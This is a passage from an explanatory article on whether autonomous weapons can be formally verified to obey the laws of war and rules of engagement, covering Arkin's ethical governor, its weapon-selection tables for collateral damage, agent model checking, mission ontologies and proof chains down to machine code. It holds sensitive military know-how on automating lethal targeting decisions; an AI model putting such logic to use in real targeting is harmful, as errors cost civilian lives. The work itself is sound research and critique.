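Each $F$ is the condition of an active prohibition, each $O$ is the condition of an active obligation, and ∨ means "or". So every prohibition's condition must be false and at least one obligation's condition must be true. *Discriminated* means the certainty score is high enough. *Proportionate* means the program has found a weapon and a firing position with acceptable expected civilian harm.

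If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor notifies friendly forces to take prisoners. If another prohibition blocks the shot, it reports the violated rule to the operator and to the mission-planning software, which can look for another plan. Nallur lists such explanations as an advantage of constraint-based methods.

### Choosing a weapon

A person rates the military necessity of each target from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The prototype used this table to decide how much collateral damage a target could justify:

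| Military necessity | No damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The program estimated the damage from figures for each weapon. These are the figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

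| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius for combatant casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan invented the values in both tables for the demonstration. The first table avoids the ratio of harm to advantage that Kwik and colleagues later proposed, but someone still has to decide how many deaths count as "low". At level 5 it also allows "high" damage with no upper limit.

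The program starts with the most effective weapon. It tries every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target, discards those that violate a prohibition, and picks the least harmful of the rest. If the harm is still too high for the target's rating, it tries the next weapon. If no weapon qualifies, it blocks the attack.

### Two simulated attacks

In both test scenarios, a drone with four Hellfires and two GBU-12s flies over two kill zones, areas where the ROE allow it to attack. For the demonstration, the software that chooses the drone's actions proposes an attack on every enemy target it identifies, so only the governor can prevent an attack.

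In the first scenario, loosely based by Arkin and colleagues on a real event, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The governor's assertions include that the target is identified, that it is inside the kill zone and that it is near a cultural landmark. The last assertion triggers a prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

In the second, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack altogether, and one obligation is true: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The search rejects positions from which a GBU-12 would damage the hospital or the apartments. It finds one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The targets have a necessity of 2, which allows low collateral damage,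 so the governor lets the drone drop the bomb.

The program stopped searching too early because it accepts the first weapon that passes, and minimises harm only for the weapon it is considering. The area in which a Hellfire endangers civilians is 10,000 times smaller than the GBU-12's, so a Hellfire might well have left the taxi unharmed. If each of the four missiles had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 59 per cent of the time. The program never compares these options, though for a target of fairly low importance a commander might prefer a 59 per cent chance of success to a 90 per cent chance with a possible civilian death.

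The scenarios also show that translating a rule into logic can change what it forbids. In English, the cultural rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical condition also forbids attacking a target near a landmark. The hospital rule seems to forbid only shots that would damage the building, since the convoy was close to a hospital and the governor rejected only the positions that would damage it. On the invented figures, a GBU-12 landing 1,000 feet from a hospital would leave it standing but endanger civilians there. The program would count those civilians in its estimate of harm, but it would not treat the shot as forbidden.

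### What the demonstration left unproved

The 2009 work formally stated the goal that no lethal action may be unethical, but it did not prove that the code achieved this goal. It therefore did not provide the guarantee that Nallur attributes to constraints like these, which is that armed robots will always obey the laws of war.

The main algorithm printed in 2009 searches for a proportionate attack and then engages the target, with no branch for when the search finds nothing. In the accompanying text, the governor blocks the attack in that case, and the 2012 version of the algorithm adds the missing branch. Trying to prove the 2009 algorithm correct would have been useful, because a model checker would probably have found immediately that the weapon could fire after a failed search.

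Dennis, Fisher and Winfield later applied model checking to a similar component in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). Their robot had to keep a person from falling into a hole. They proved that the robot would choose an action predicted to end with the person in the hole only if every other action had the same predicted outcome. The proof does not show that the predictions are right.

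The governor's design diagram specified deontic logic, but the prototype used propositional logic, in which each assertion is either true or false and has no internal structure. Arkin and colleagues later argued that first-order predicate logic, which can also describe objects and the relations between them, was enough because the law of war and ROE are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. That seems reasonable for a program that can only block shots. But the prototype's rules used "target near a medical facility" as a single true-or-false input, so a proof about the rules would not catch an error in the code that measures the distance.

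Missing information is a more serious problem. If the governor has no evidence that the target is an enemy convoy, the obligation to attack convoys stays false and does not support a shot. But the prohibition presumably also stays false when the governor has no evidence of a nearby hospital, for example because the hospital is missing from the map, and the shot can then go ahead. A safer rule would require positive evidence that the area is clear, such as a recent and complete map.

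The use of obligations is also odd. Most ROE permit force without requiring it, but the governor blocks every shot that no obligation supports, so a commander who wants to permit attacks on convoys has to write that the drone "must" attack them. This makes no practical difference within the governor, which only checks attacks that other software proposes and does nothing if an obligation goes unmet. The prototype's obligations work as permissions, and it would be clearer to call them that. The wording would matter a great deal if engineers later gave the same rules to the software that plans attacks.

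These checks depend on identifying targets correctly. Arkin and colleagues assumed that accurate identification would eventually be possible, but wrote in 2012 that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that someone or something must classify a situation before any coded rule can apply. For example, a captured soldier is protected, while a civilian who takes part in the fighting may be a lawful target.

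Arkin said in a Robohub interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), that the prototype was a proof of concept and "not intended to be fielded". He recommended such systems only for narrow missions, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and for wars between states rather than counter-insurgency. His team avoided machine learning in the military version because they feared a robot would start to generalise about its targets in the field.

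### A running total of mistakes

The same project produced an "ethical adaptor" that responds to harm the governor fails to predict. After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with its estimate. If the damage is significantly worse, the program adds to a running total called "guilt", which the robot cannot reduce during the mission. As the total rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. Arkin and colleagues stress that the variable does not mean the robot feels anything.

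In one simulated mission, the robot drops a bomb expecting no civilian harm, but two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The two deaths add 2 points, exceeding the permitted level of civilian casualties adds 50, and the excess damage to buildings adds 25. The program then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance; more important missions can have a lower multiplier. With these weights, which were arbitrary placeholders, the adaptor mainly penalises unexpected harm. Deaths that the robot had predicted and the table allowed would have added little or nothing.

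That makes the adaptor a poor model of guilt but a fairly sensible runtime monitor. A bad prediction is evidence that the governor's other approvals may be wrong too, so it makes sense to restrict the weapons until someone has investigated. But this works only if someone notices the harm. In the simulation, ground troops reported the deaths, but when a drone operates far from friendly forces, there might be no one to report the deaths it causes.

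*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes that governors judge single actions or short plans, and proposes a cumulative measure called "mechanical guilt" to track behaviour over time. This criticism is fair for the governor alone, but the adaptor already kept a similar running total.

### Objections to an "ethical" governor

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the comparison with a steam engine is dangerously misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work because the engine may destroy itself without it. The people who build and operate a weapon have conflicting interests, because they may also want it to fire when the rules forbid it. Matthias concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

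The design leaves room for abuse. Operators can deactivate rules, and the person who rates the target's necessity and sets the minimum certainty score may have an interest in the mission. A proof that no shot violates an active prohibition would still hold if someone switched off the rule about hospitals. The design reduces this risk by requiring two permissions to change the law-of-war rules and by requiring a person to accept responsibility before the robot can use force. Verification would have to cover those controls as well as the firing logic.

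Matthias also objects that algorithms leave out conscience and dissent, and that Arkin confuses law, ROE and morality. The governor can refuse an attack only for reasons written down in advance, whereas a soldier can refuse an order for a reason nobody anticipated. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), the final report to the Army, Arkin called the system an artificial "conscience", which invites this criticism. The report also describes a survey in which 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, though 56 per cent rejected letting such robots take human life. The typical respondent was a young Western man with a positive attitude to technology, so the figures may not reflect wider opinion.

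In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014), Arkin replies that a robot might follow the law of war as well as soldiers do without having all of a person's moral faculties. He and his colleagues also argue that the law already contains much compassion, because it protects civilians and the wounded, so a robot that obeys it strictly will act compassionately. This answers the objection about conscience if the claim is only that the robot obeys certain rules, but it does not justify calling the robot ethical.

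Sharkey raises a more technical problem in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He distinguishes an "easy" proportionality problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least collateral damage, from a "hard" one, deciding whether to use force at all. The governor's search is an attempt to solve the easy problem. For the hard one, the governor relies on the necessity rating and the table, both of which people supply. Arkin said in the Robohub interview that a human assigns the military necessity. He and Sharkey seem to disagree more about whether a rating made in advance is good enough than about what the program does.

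Arkin argues more broadly that robots could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers, who sometimes commit crimes under stress. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow accepts that narrow missions make targets easier to identify, but objects that Arkin's argument relies on consequentialism, the contested view that only outcomes matter morally. He thinks killing by machine may fail to show people the respect they are owed, even if it saves lives overall. He grants that what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention, and no proof about a release gate could settle the dispute.

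### Rules of engagement as executable orders

Many later governors are for civilian robots. Arkin's group adapted theirs to monitor conversations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers, using guidance from occupational therapy instead of the law of war. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the idea to robot arms, and *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a formal model to keep a system within social, legal and ethical rules while it runs.

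*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes running rules of engagement as executable clauses. Its "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" (AULA) is a legal and technical system for AI agents of all kinds, from purchasing software to drones. An independent registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. For a military drone, this would be the defence force, and a separate record would name the officer accountable for the drone's use.

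A planner would write the mission order in the usual format and add executable clauses. Each clause would pair a paragraph of the order with a rule that states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A component called the "legal interlock" would check each act against these rules before the system carries it out. It could allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named officer, or forward it to a central server that has information the interlock lacks. If the officer approved an escalated act, the interlock would carry out only the act described. The 2009 governor reported blocked attacks to the operator, but it had no comparable procedure for getting a decision.

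AULA also ties a weapon's authority to a registered version of its software. If retraining changes the software after its legal review, the next check should detect the change, and the weapon can lose some or all of its authority. Engineers could also use this check to see when they need a new proof. The interlock can also reject data if it cannot confirm their source or someone has altered them. That would stop some enemy deception, but it would not prevent the mistake with the muddy ambulance, because there the camera data are genuine and the label is wrong.

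Lost communications are harder to deal with. AULA would load the rules onto the drone before launch, in some cases onto a dedicated chip, so that the drone could keep applying them without a link. The drone would have authority to fire only within a time limit and an area set by the commander. Suppose the commander withdraws permission at 02:10, but jamming delays the message until 02:40. For half an hour the drone can keep firing, and every shot passes the check, because the check establishes only that the drone was authorised at last contact and that the authorisation has not expired. A shorter time limit reduces this danger, but a jammed drone would then lose its authority to fire sooner.

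AULA's option of requiring several officers' systems to approve an attack seems to have the opposite problem, because jamming would prevent the attack if those systems are not on board the drone. This failure is safer, but it would give the enemy an easy defence.

In the proposal's chapter on limits, the commander and the legal officer judge distinction and proportionality, and software may inform their judgments but not make them. This is narrower and more plausible than the defence chapter's claim that the system applies the commander's judgment to each engagement.

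*Law at the Speed of AI* also acknowledges that AULA has no formal specification yet, so its statements that it prevents certain failures "by construction" are only design claims. One property it still has to prove is that authority never grows when one system delegates to another. If $A_k$ is the set of actions that the $k$th system in a chain may take, the requirement is

$$A_{k+1} \subseteq A_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

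where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. A proof that each delegation step preserves this would cover chains of any length. A lead drone with permission to attack vehicles in one valley could then never authorise another drone to attack outside it. But the property does not limit the total harm. Twenty drones could each have permission to attack the same convoy, and together they might do far more damage than the commander expected. AULA provides for separate limits on a group as a whole, which would need their own proof.

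There is little evidence so far about how AULA would work in a weapon. The paper's worked military example is an unarmed search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise, and the paper leaves lethal weapons to a later one. Simulations of the general system are under way, but the results, including how much delay the interlock adds to each decision, are still to come. Most of the authors work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the architecture. Engineers who want to prove that a weapon cannot fire outside its ROE would probably do better to start with something like the governor's short list of conditions, which is small enough to check completely.

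## Can the decision program be checked in every case before launch?

Engineers can check every case of a program as small as the patrol drone's and prove that the drone fires only when its stored information allows the shot. It is harder to prove that the information is still true when the drone fires, because the world can change after the last sensor reading.

### A model with 3,072 states

Suppose the engineers model five facts about the world, one for each of the drone's rules, such as whether the target has surrendered. The drone keeps a recorded copy of each fact, which makes ten yes-or-no values. The program is always in one of three phases, so the model has

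$$2^{10} \times 3 = 3{,}072$$

states. In the "sense" phase, the drone copies the five facts into its records. Assume for now that it always copies them correctly. In the "decide" phase, the release gate looks at the records. If all five allow a shot, the program moves on to "release" and the weapon fires. Otherwise it goes back to "sense", as it also does after firing.

In the model, any of the five facts may change between one phase and the next, even in ways that are impossible in reality. For example, a target 10 kilometres outside the area can be inside it one step later. These impossible changes can cause false alarms, but they can't make the check miss a violation, because the model still includes everything that could really happen.

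The model checker starts with every record set to "no" and follows every possible step. It reaches 2,080 of the 3,072 states. In all of the other 992, the weapon fires although the records forbid it. The program can never get into those states, so the rule holds of the drone's records:

$$\Box\,(\text{Release} \to \text{the records allow the shot})$$

The same rule fails when checked against the actual facts. The weapon fires in 32 of the reachable states, and in 31 of them at least one of those facts makes the shot impermissible.

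### A surrender at the wrong moment

This is one of the shortest counterexamples. The other four facts allow the shot throughout.

| Phase | Has the target surrendered? | The drone's record | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | No | No | The drone copies the facts |
| Decide | No | No | The gate approves the shot |
| Release | Yes | No | The weapon fires |

The sensors and the gate both worked correctly, but the delay alone broke the rule. A perception system that misidentified the target would also add wrong records.

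Sensing again just before release solves the problem only if the drone reads the facts, checks them and fires in a single step, during which the world cannot change. If the engineers add a separate second "sense" phase instead, the model checker finds the same problem, because the target can surrender after the second look. With the single step, the weapon fires in only one reachable state, in which all five facts and all five records allow the shot, so the rule holds for the world as well as for the drone's records. The engineers should also confirm that the drone can still reach that state, because a drone that never fires would pass the same check.

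No real weapon can do all this in an instant. If 0.2 seconds pass between the last camera image and the shot, the proof assumes that none of the five facts changes in that time, which is more reasonable for some facts than for others. The software can delay a withdrawal of authorisation until after the shot, if the people who write the ROE accept that. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a gate that checks for 515 metres from a hospital can check for 519 instead. But no safety margin helps with surrender, because a person can raise their hands at any moment.

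For surrender, as for a withdrawn authorisation, the engineers can either shorten the delay or allow for it in the specification. Allowing for the delay makes the rule weaker, but the drone can meet it if someone has measured the delay on the real hardware.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

The patrol drone makes only one kind of decision, but a pilotless aircraft also has to taxi, navigate, monitor its fuel and respond to air traffic control. Researchers at the University of Liverpool wrote programs for these tasks as belief-desire-intention agents. An agent's beliefs are its stored statements about the world, like the drone's records. Its desires, or goals, are outcomes it should bring about, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing and its plans for reaching them. These terms are metaphors and do not imply that the program has a mind.

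In Gwendolen, the language they used, each plan has a trigger, a guard (the conditions for using the plan) and a list of actions. A plan for the patrol drone might look like this:

`+shot_requested : {B in_area, B permitted_target, B authorised, ~B near_protected, ~B surrendered} <- release`

When a request to fire arrives, the program checks the guard in curly brackets and releases the weapon if the guard is true. B means "the agent believes", and ~B means that the agent has no such belief. A drone that has never looked for signs of surrender would therefore satisfy the last condition. Arkin's governor seems to have the same weakness, and the remedy is similar. The guard should require the agent to believe that the target has not surrendered, and the program would store that belief only after the drone had looked for signs of surrender.

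An agent model checker runs the agent's actual program inside a modified version of Java. Whenever the program could continue in several ways, the checker tries one, then backs up and tries the others. Engineers therefore do not need to build a separate model of the agent, which might differ from the program, but they still need to describe what information the agent could receive.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain what such a check can establish. They feed the agent every possible combination of incoming information, without modelling how the world produces it. Instead of trying to prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, they prove

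$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}_{\text{agent}}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

They explain this formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is literally stronger than that, because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no information would satisfy the English version but not the formula. The formula is the better requirement for a weapon.

Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. They mainly ask whether the agent would decide as a human operator should, given the same information. That is a sensible question for a program that replaces a pilot, but the original patrol drone would pass this kind of verification even when it fires at a target that has just surrendered.

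### Pilotless aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The Liverpool researchers used this method to check simulated, unarmed aircraft against Britain's Rules of the Air. These are civil rules, not rules of engagement, but the work is an example of checking a program against rules written for people.

*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) took three rules from a document of about 15,000 words. Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission. The first two rules conflict if another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome, so the team added an exception to the formula for left turns.

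They built a simple version of the controller for SPIN, a standard model checker, and a more capable agent with 44 plans in Gwendolen. Both obeyed all three rules. SPIN took milliseconds to check a rule, while the agent model checker took minutes or hours. The agent model checker also found a mistake that the team had planted in the agent. The mistake stopped the agent from putting collision avoidance ahead of navigation, so it would turn right to avoid the other aircraft and then left to get back on course.

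Webster and colleagues then made the agent respond to what the other pilot seemed to be doing. If the approaching aircraft dipped its left wing, the agent would also turn left, because turning right could cause a collision. This broke the written rule, so they changed the specification to allow it. A good pilot would probably do the same, and the change seems right. But it means the final proof was about the researchers' interpretation of the rule. If engineers found that a weapon needed an exception to its ROE, they would have to ask the commander before changing the specification.

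The larger study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014), checked 23 properties, eight of them from the Rules of the Air. The other 15 described "airmanship", things a competent pilot does that the rules do not mention, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. The team got these mainly by interviewing experts. A similar list for a weapon might include habits that soldiers learn in training but that the ROE do not mention.

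One rule requires the commander of an aircraft to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. The formula for this rule is satisfied if, whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has switched to its emergency-avoidance mode. Webster and colleagues argue that this is enough because the agent has no other way to avoid a collision. The duty then depends on the design, since an aircraft built with fewer options has fewer measures to take. The law of war's duty to take feasible precautions could be weakened in the same way if engineers counted only the precautions their drone could already take. The formula also has no deadline, so switching modes after the collision would satisfy it.

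Another rule requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from other aircraft, people and structures. To check it, the team had to model positions and speeds. They tested one situation, an aircraft approaching head-on at the same height, and the rule held at every sensor range they tried, from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre.

They also compared the model with a more detailed flight simulator. With the sensor at full range, the model predicted that the aircraft would pass 1,129 feet apart, but in the simulator they passed 820 feet apart. Much of the difference arose because the model's aircraft turned instantly. After the team added a realistic turning rate, the model's figure fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than the simulator's. The error did not matter here because both distances were well above the 500-foot minimum. But if the model had predicted 560 feet with the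 same error, the real distance would have been 451 feet, and the aircraft would have broken the rule despite passing the proof.

A simple model can cover cases that a more detailed one misses. If the modelled sensor can report either "aircraft ahead" or "clear", the checker examines how the agent responds to both. A realistic model of one flight might never produce "aircraft ahead", so the checker would never examine the agent's response to it. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

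The same study found a real bug in how the agent handled old fuel readings. The agent received a new reading at three points in the flight but deleted the old one at only two of them, so it could keep two different readings and approve a route using the wrong one. Flight simulations had missed the bug because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. The model checker found it in under six minutes. After the team added the missing deletion, a complete check of only 365 states took 1 hour and 58 minutes, or about 20 seconds per state, on a computer from 2012. At that rate, 3,072 states would take about 17 hours. Computers are much faster now, but checking an agent's program still takes far more computation than checking a simple model.

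### Choosing the least bad plan

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) introduced ETHAN, an extension of Gwendolen for cases where every plan breaks a rule. The agent normally uses plans that engineers have already verified. If none of them works, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent chooses the least bad plan using a ranking that people wrote in advance.

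In one example, a pilotless aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, and the planner offers three routes. A higher number means a more serious concern.

| Route | What it risks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging the aircraft (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damaging the aircraft (1), hitting a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

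ETHAN compares the most serious risk of each route, and uses the number of violations to settle ties. It turns left.

The code that accompanies this example numbers the concerns in the opposite order, from 4 for damaging the aircraft to 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, that ranking would make the aircraft continue straight on. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, so the numbers in the code are probably a misprint. A proof that the agent obeys its ranking would not reveal such a mistake, because an agent with the reversed ranking would obey that ranking too.

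The researchers proved essentially that property. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* summarises it, the agent chooses a plan that violates a principle only if all other available options are worse. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) adds the condition "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner fails to label a route as endangering people, the agent may choose it and the proof will still hold. The planners in the 2013 examples were stand-ins that returned prepared answers, so the work did not test whether a real planner would label its plans correctly.

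Dennis and Fisher (2024) recall checking the agent with every combination of available plans. In one case, they showed that an aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. Three plans give 7 combinations, not counting the case where none is available, but twenty give more than a million, so the computation needed grows quickly. They also argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system, because some dilemmas have no agreed solution.

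The 2013 paper assumes that the aircraft operates only in civilian settings, and its method would need to change for a weapon. ETHAN may violate any concern if the alternatives are worse, but a weapon must not violate the ban on attacking people who have surrendered, however badly the mission is going. It would be safer for a release gate to remove every forbidden attack first. Something like ETHAN could then choose among the remaining plans, which always include holding fire, and help with conflicts between duties, such as whether to stay with a convoy or go to report wounded people.

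### Checking a whole mission

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked directly on military missions, mostly for underwater vehicles. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013), they treat ROE as constraints on an ordinary mission plan. They argue that a robot can follow such a plan without human-like moral judgment, just as a naval unit can follow its orders without solving ethical puzzles.

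The plan is a set of goals linked by arrows. In the main example, the vehicle first searches area A. If the search succeeds, it takes a sample there, and if the search fails, it searches area B. After area B it meets another vehicle and then returns to a recovery point. If it cannot get the sample, it goes straight to the recovery point. Each goal ends in success or failure, and the plan has no loops, so the mission can unfold in only 18 ways. A person can test them all at a keyboard. The program prints each order, the person types whether it succeeded, and the program moves to the next goal. An officer who has done this can reasonably take responsibility for the orders.

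At first, the researchers counted breaking a constraint as one more way to fail a goal. The 2013 paper suggested making it a third outcome, and *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) adopted this. Failing a goal and breaking a constraint often call for different responses. A vehicle that loses track of an enemy submarine might search somewhere else, but if the submarine enters a protected marine reserve, the vehicle might have to stop and ask its commander whether to follow. If all five goals had a third outcome, and every violation before the recovery stage sent the vehicle to the recovery point, the number of possible missions would rise from 18 to 51, which is still few enough to check by hand. Plans with loops are harder to check, but the later work allows them if each loop has a time limit, so that the mission must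 end.

The 2022 system also checks missions automatically using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. The ontology records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can identify, meaning it can detect when it is about to break them. Reasoning software can then check whether the assigned vehicles can carry out the mission and whether any way of doing so would break a constraint. Brutzman and colleagues gave up an earlier version in the programming language Prolog because some of its checks might never have finished.

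A major limitation is that the ontology assumes the vehicle can recognise an imminent violation. Someone enters "this vehicle can identify this constraint", and the proof relies on that entry. The conditions that count as an imminent violation are described outside the model, in text and diagrams for the developers. For the patrol drone, an engineer could enter "can identify surrender" without testing the camera on a person with raised hands. The mission would pass, and the proof would not cover a surrender that happened after the last camera image.

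Two features of the ontology language can also hide errors. It uses open-world reasoning, which treats missing information as unknown, not false. Suppose every goal must have a vehicle, but the planner forgets to assign one to the search of area B. The reasoner may infer that some unnamed vehicle will do it, instead of reporting an error. The language also does not assume that different names refer to different things. If each attack may have only one authorising officer and the file lists both Lee and Ortiz, the reasoner can infer that they are the same person. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid these problems.

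The method is easier to apply underwater than it would be on land. Brutzman and colleagues point out that there are few civilians underwater and that charts usually show structures on the seabed. They also designed their vehicles to abort the mission or consult a commander on reaching a legal or moral limit. The patrol drone on a busy road would meet many more such limits, often with less time to consult anyone. Still, the method is useful for finding mistakes in the order of a mission's steps, such as a failed search that leads directly to an attack.

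### Several drones at once

Adding vehicles multiplies the number of states. Two copies of the patrol drone, each with its own target, have 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million, joint states. If engineers also model positions, the numbers soon become hopeless. One drone on a grid of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 possible positions. Ten drones that may share squares have

$$(10^4)^{10} = 10^{40}$$

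joint positions. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe. If the drones are identical, the checker can ignore which drone is in which square, but this divides the total by at most 3.6 million.

This growth in the number of states limits model checking, a very popular method. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 181 papers, model checking appeared 130 times and theorem proving 18 times. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that the number of states may be one reason theorem proving has become more common in recent years.

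Engineers can often avoid the problem through abstraction, which means keeping only the details that the rule depends on. The rule about the assigned area depends only on whether the drone and its target are inside it, so the engineers can record "inside" or "outside" for each of the ten drones instead of its exact square. That leaves $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. As in the patrol drone's model, the abstract drones may jump in and out of the area in ways that real drones could not. If the rule still holds, it also holds for the real drones, as long as the program that turns coordinates into "inside" or "outside" is correct.

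Abstraction leaves more cases to check when the rule concerns the drones' positions relative to each other. To check that no two of the ten drones come too close, the engineers need a yes-or-no value for each of the 45 pairs, which gives about 35 trillion combinations. Many of them are geometrically impossible, but the checker needs extra information to rule them out.

Another approach is to check one drone at a time. Dennis and colleagues verify a single agent against every message it might receive, then combine the results in a logical proof about the whole group. If one patrol drone never fires outside its area, whatever messages the other nine send it, then none of ten identical drones will either, so the engineers need to search the 3,072 states only once.

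This does not work directly for rules about the group's total. Suppose the ROE allow at most two missiles against any one vehicle, and one has already been fired. Two drones each have a record of that missile, and both fire another. Each drone obeyed the rule according to its records, but the group has now fired three missiles at the vehicle. As in the surrender example, the problem is delayed information, this time about another drone. One solution is to create exactly two permits for each target and require a drone to use one up with every missile. The engineers can then check that a single drone never fires without a permit, and separately prove that the system never creates a third permit for the same target. The drawback is that a drone without a permit cannot fire if it loses contact.

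Published models of armed drones working together are much simpler than this. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes three drones attacking one target, controlled by a ground station. But its formal model contains only two drones and the station, and has five states: before the order, after the order, after a strike by the first drone only, after a strike by the second drone only, and after both strikes.

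Of the five formulas checked about what the drones and the station know, three were true. For example, everyone knows that if one drone received the station's order, the other did too, because the station sends it to both at once. The other two formulas were false. The drones could not ensure by themselves that anyone would learn of an attack order, because only the station can send one. The drones and the station together also had no way to ensure that everyone would eventually know that a particular drone had hit the target.

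That last result would matter for a rule that limits the number of strikes, since a drone that does not know about an earlier hit may attack again. But Yu and colleagues did not check any rule of engagement. Their model does not include civilians, protected sites or surrender, and it allows the station to order another attack after both drones have struck.

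## Does the proof reach the code that runs in the weapon?

The patrol drone's 3,072-state model describes a program, but the drone runs separate code. Suppose a programmer writes the release gate in C. To keep shots away from a hospital, the code subtracts the 515-metre safe distance from the target's distance to the hospital and allows the shot if the result is positive. But it stores the result in a 16-bit variable that cannot hold negative numbers. For a target 300 metres from the hospital, the result should be −215, but the variable wraps round to 65,321 and the gate allows the shot. Checking the model would not reveal this mistake, because the model records only whether the target is near a protected site.

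### From the model to the machine code

To rule out such mistakes, engineers can prove that the C code behaves only in ways the model allows. The processor does not run C, however. A compiler first translates it into machine code, and that step needs a proof too. Together the proofs form a chain:

$$\text{machine code} \subseteq \text{C code} \subseteq \text{model} \subseteq \text{allowed by the rules}$$

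Each term stands for a set of possible behaviours. If all three links hold, the machine code cannot break the rules. If the first link is missing, a faulty compiler can produce machine code that breaks them, even if the other two proofs are correct.

Compilers have faults. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the example of John Regehr, a researcher who tested C compilers with randomised programs and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. They were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the hardware model, which the proof assumed to be correct.

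The best-known proof that reaches machine code is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls programs' access to memory and devices). seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, and Fisher and colleagues put its proof of correctness at about 480,000 lines. The first version of the proof, described in *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. For some processors, the team later removed that assumption by adding an automatic check that the machine code matches the C code.

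Every further link replaces one assumption with others that are usually smaller:

| Link | What a proof can show | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Model to C code | The code does only what the model allows | The compiler is correct |
| C code to machine code | The machine code does what the C code does | The processor behaves as its model predicts |
| Operating system | Other programs cannot change the gate's memory | Start-up code and attached devices behave correctly |
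| Hardware | A chip's design meets its specification | The physical chip and wiring work |

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's proof leaves out. The list includes about 340 lines of handwritten low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof also assumes that no device misbehaves when it writes directly to memory. That matters for a drone, because a camera may well deliver its images this way, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. Engineers have to verify the software that controls such a device as well.

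The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the kernel's verified code since it completed the proof in 2009, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. It has also found defects in versions that the proof does not cover, such as some for multicore processors. A weapon manufacturer would have to check that the proof covers its own processor and settings.

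### Closing every other path to the weapon

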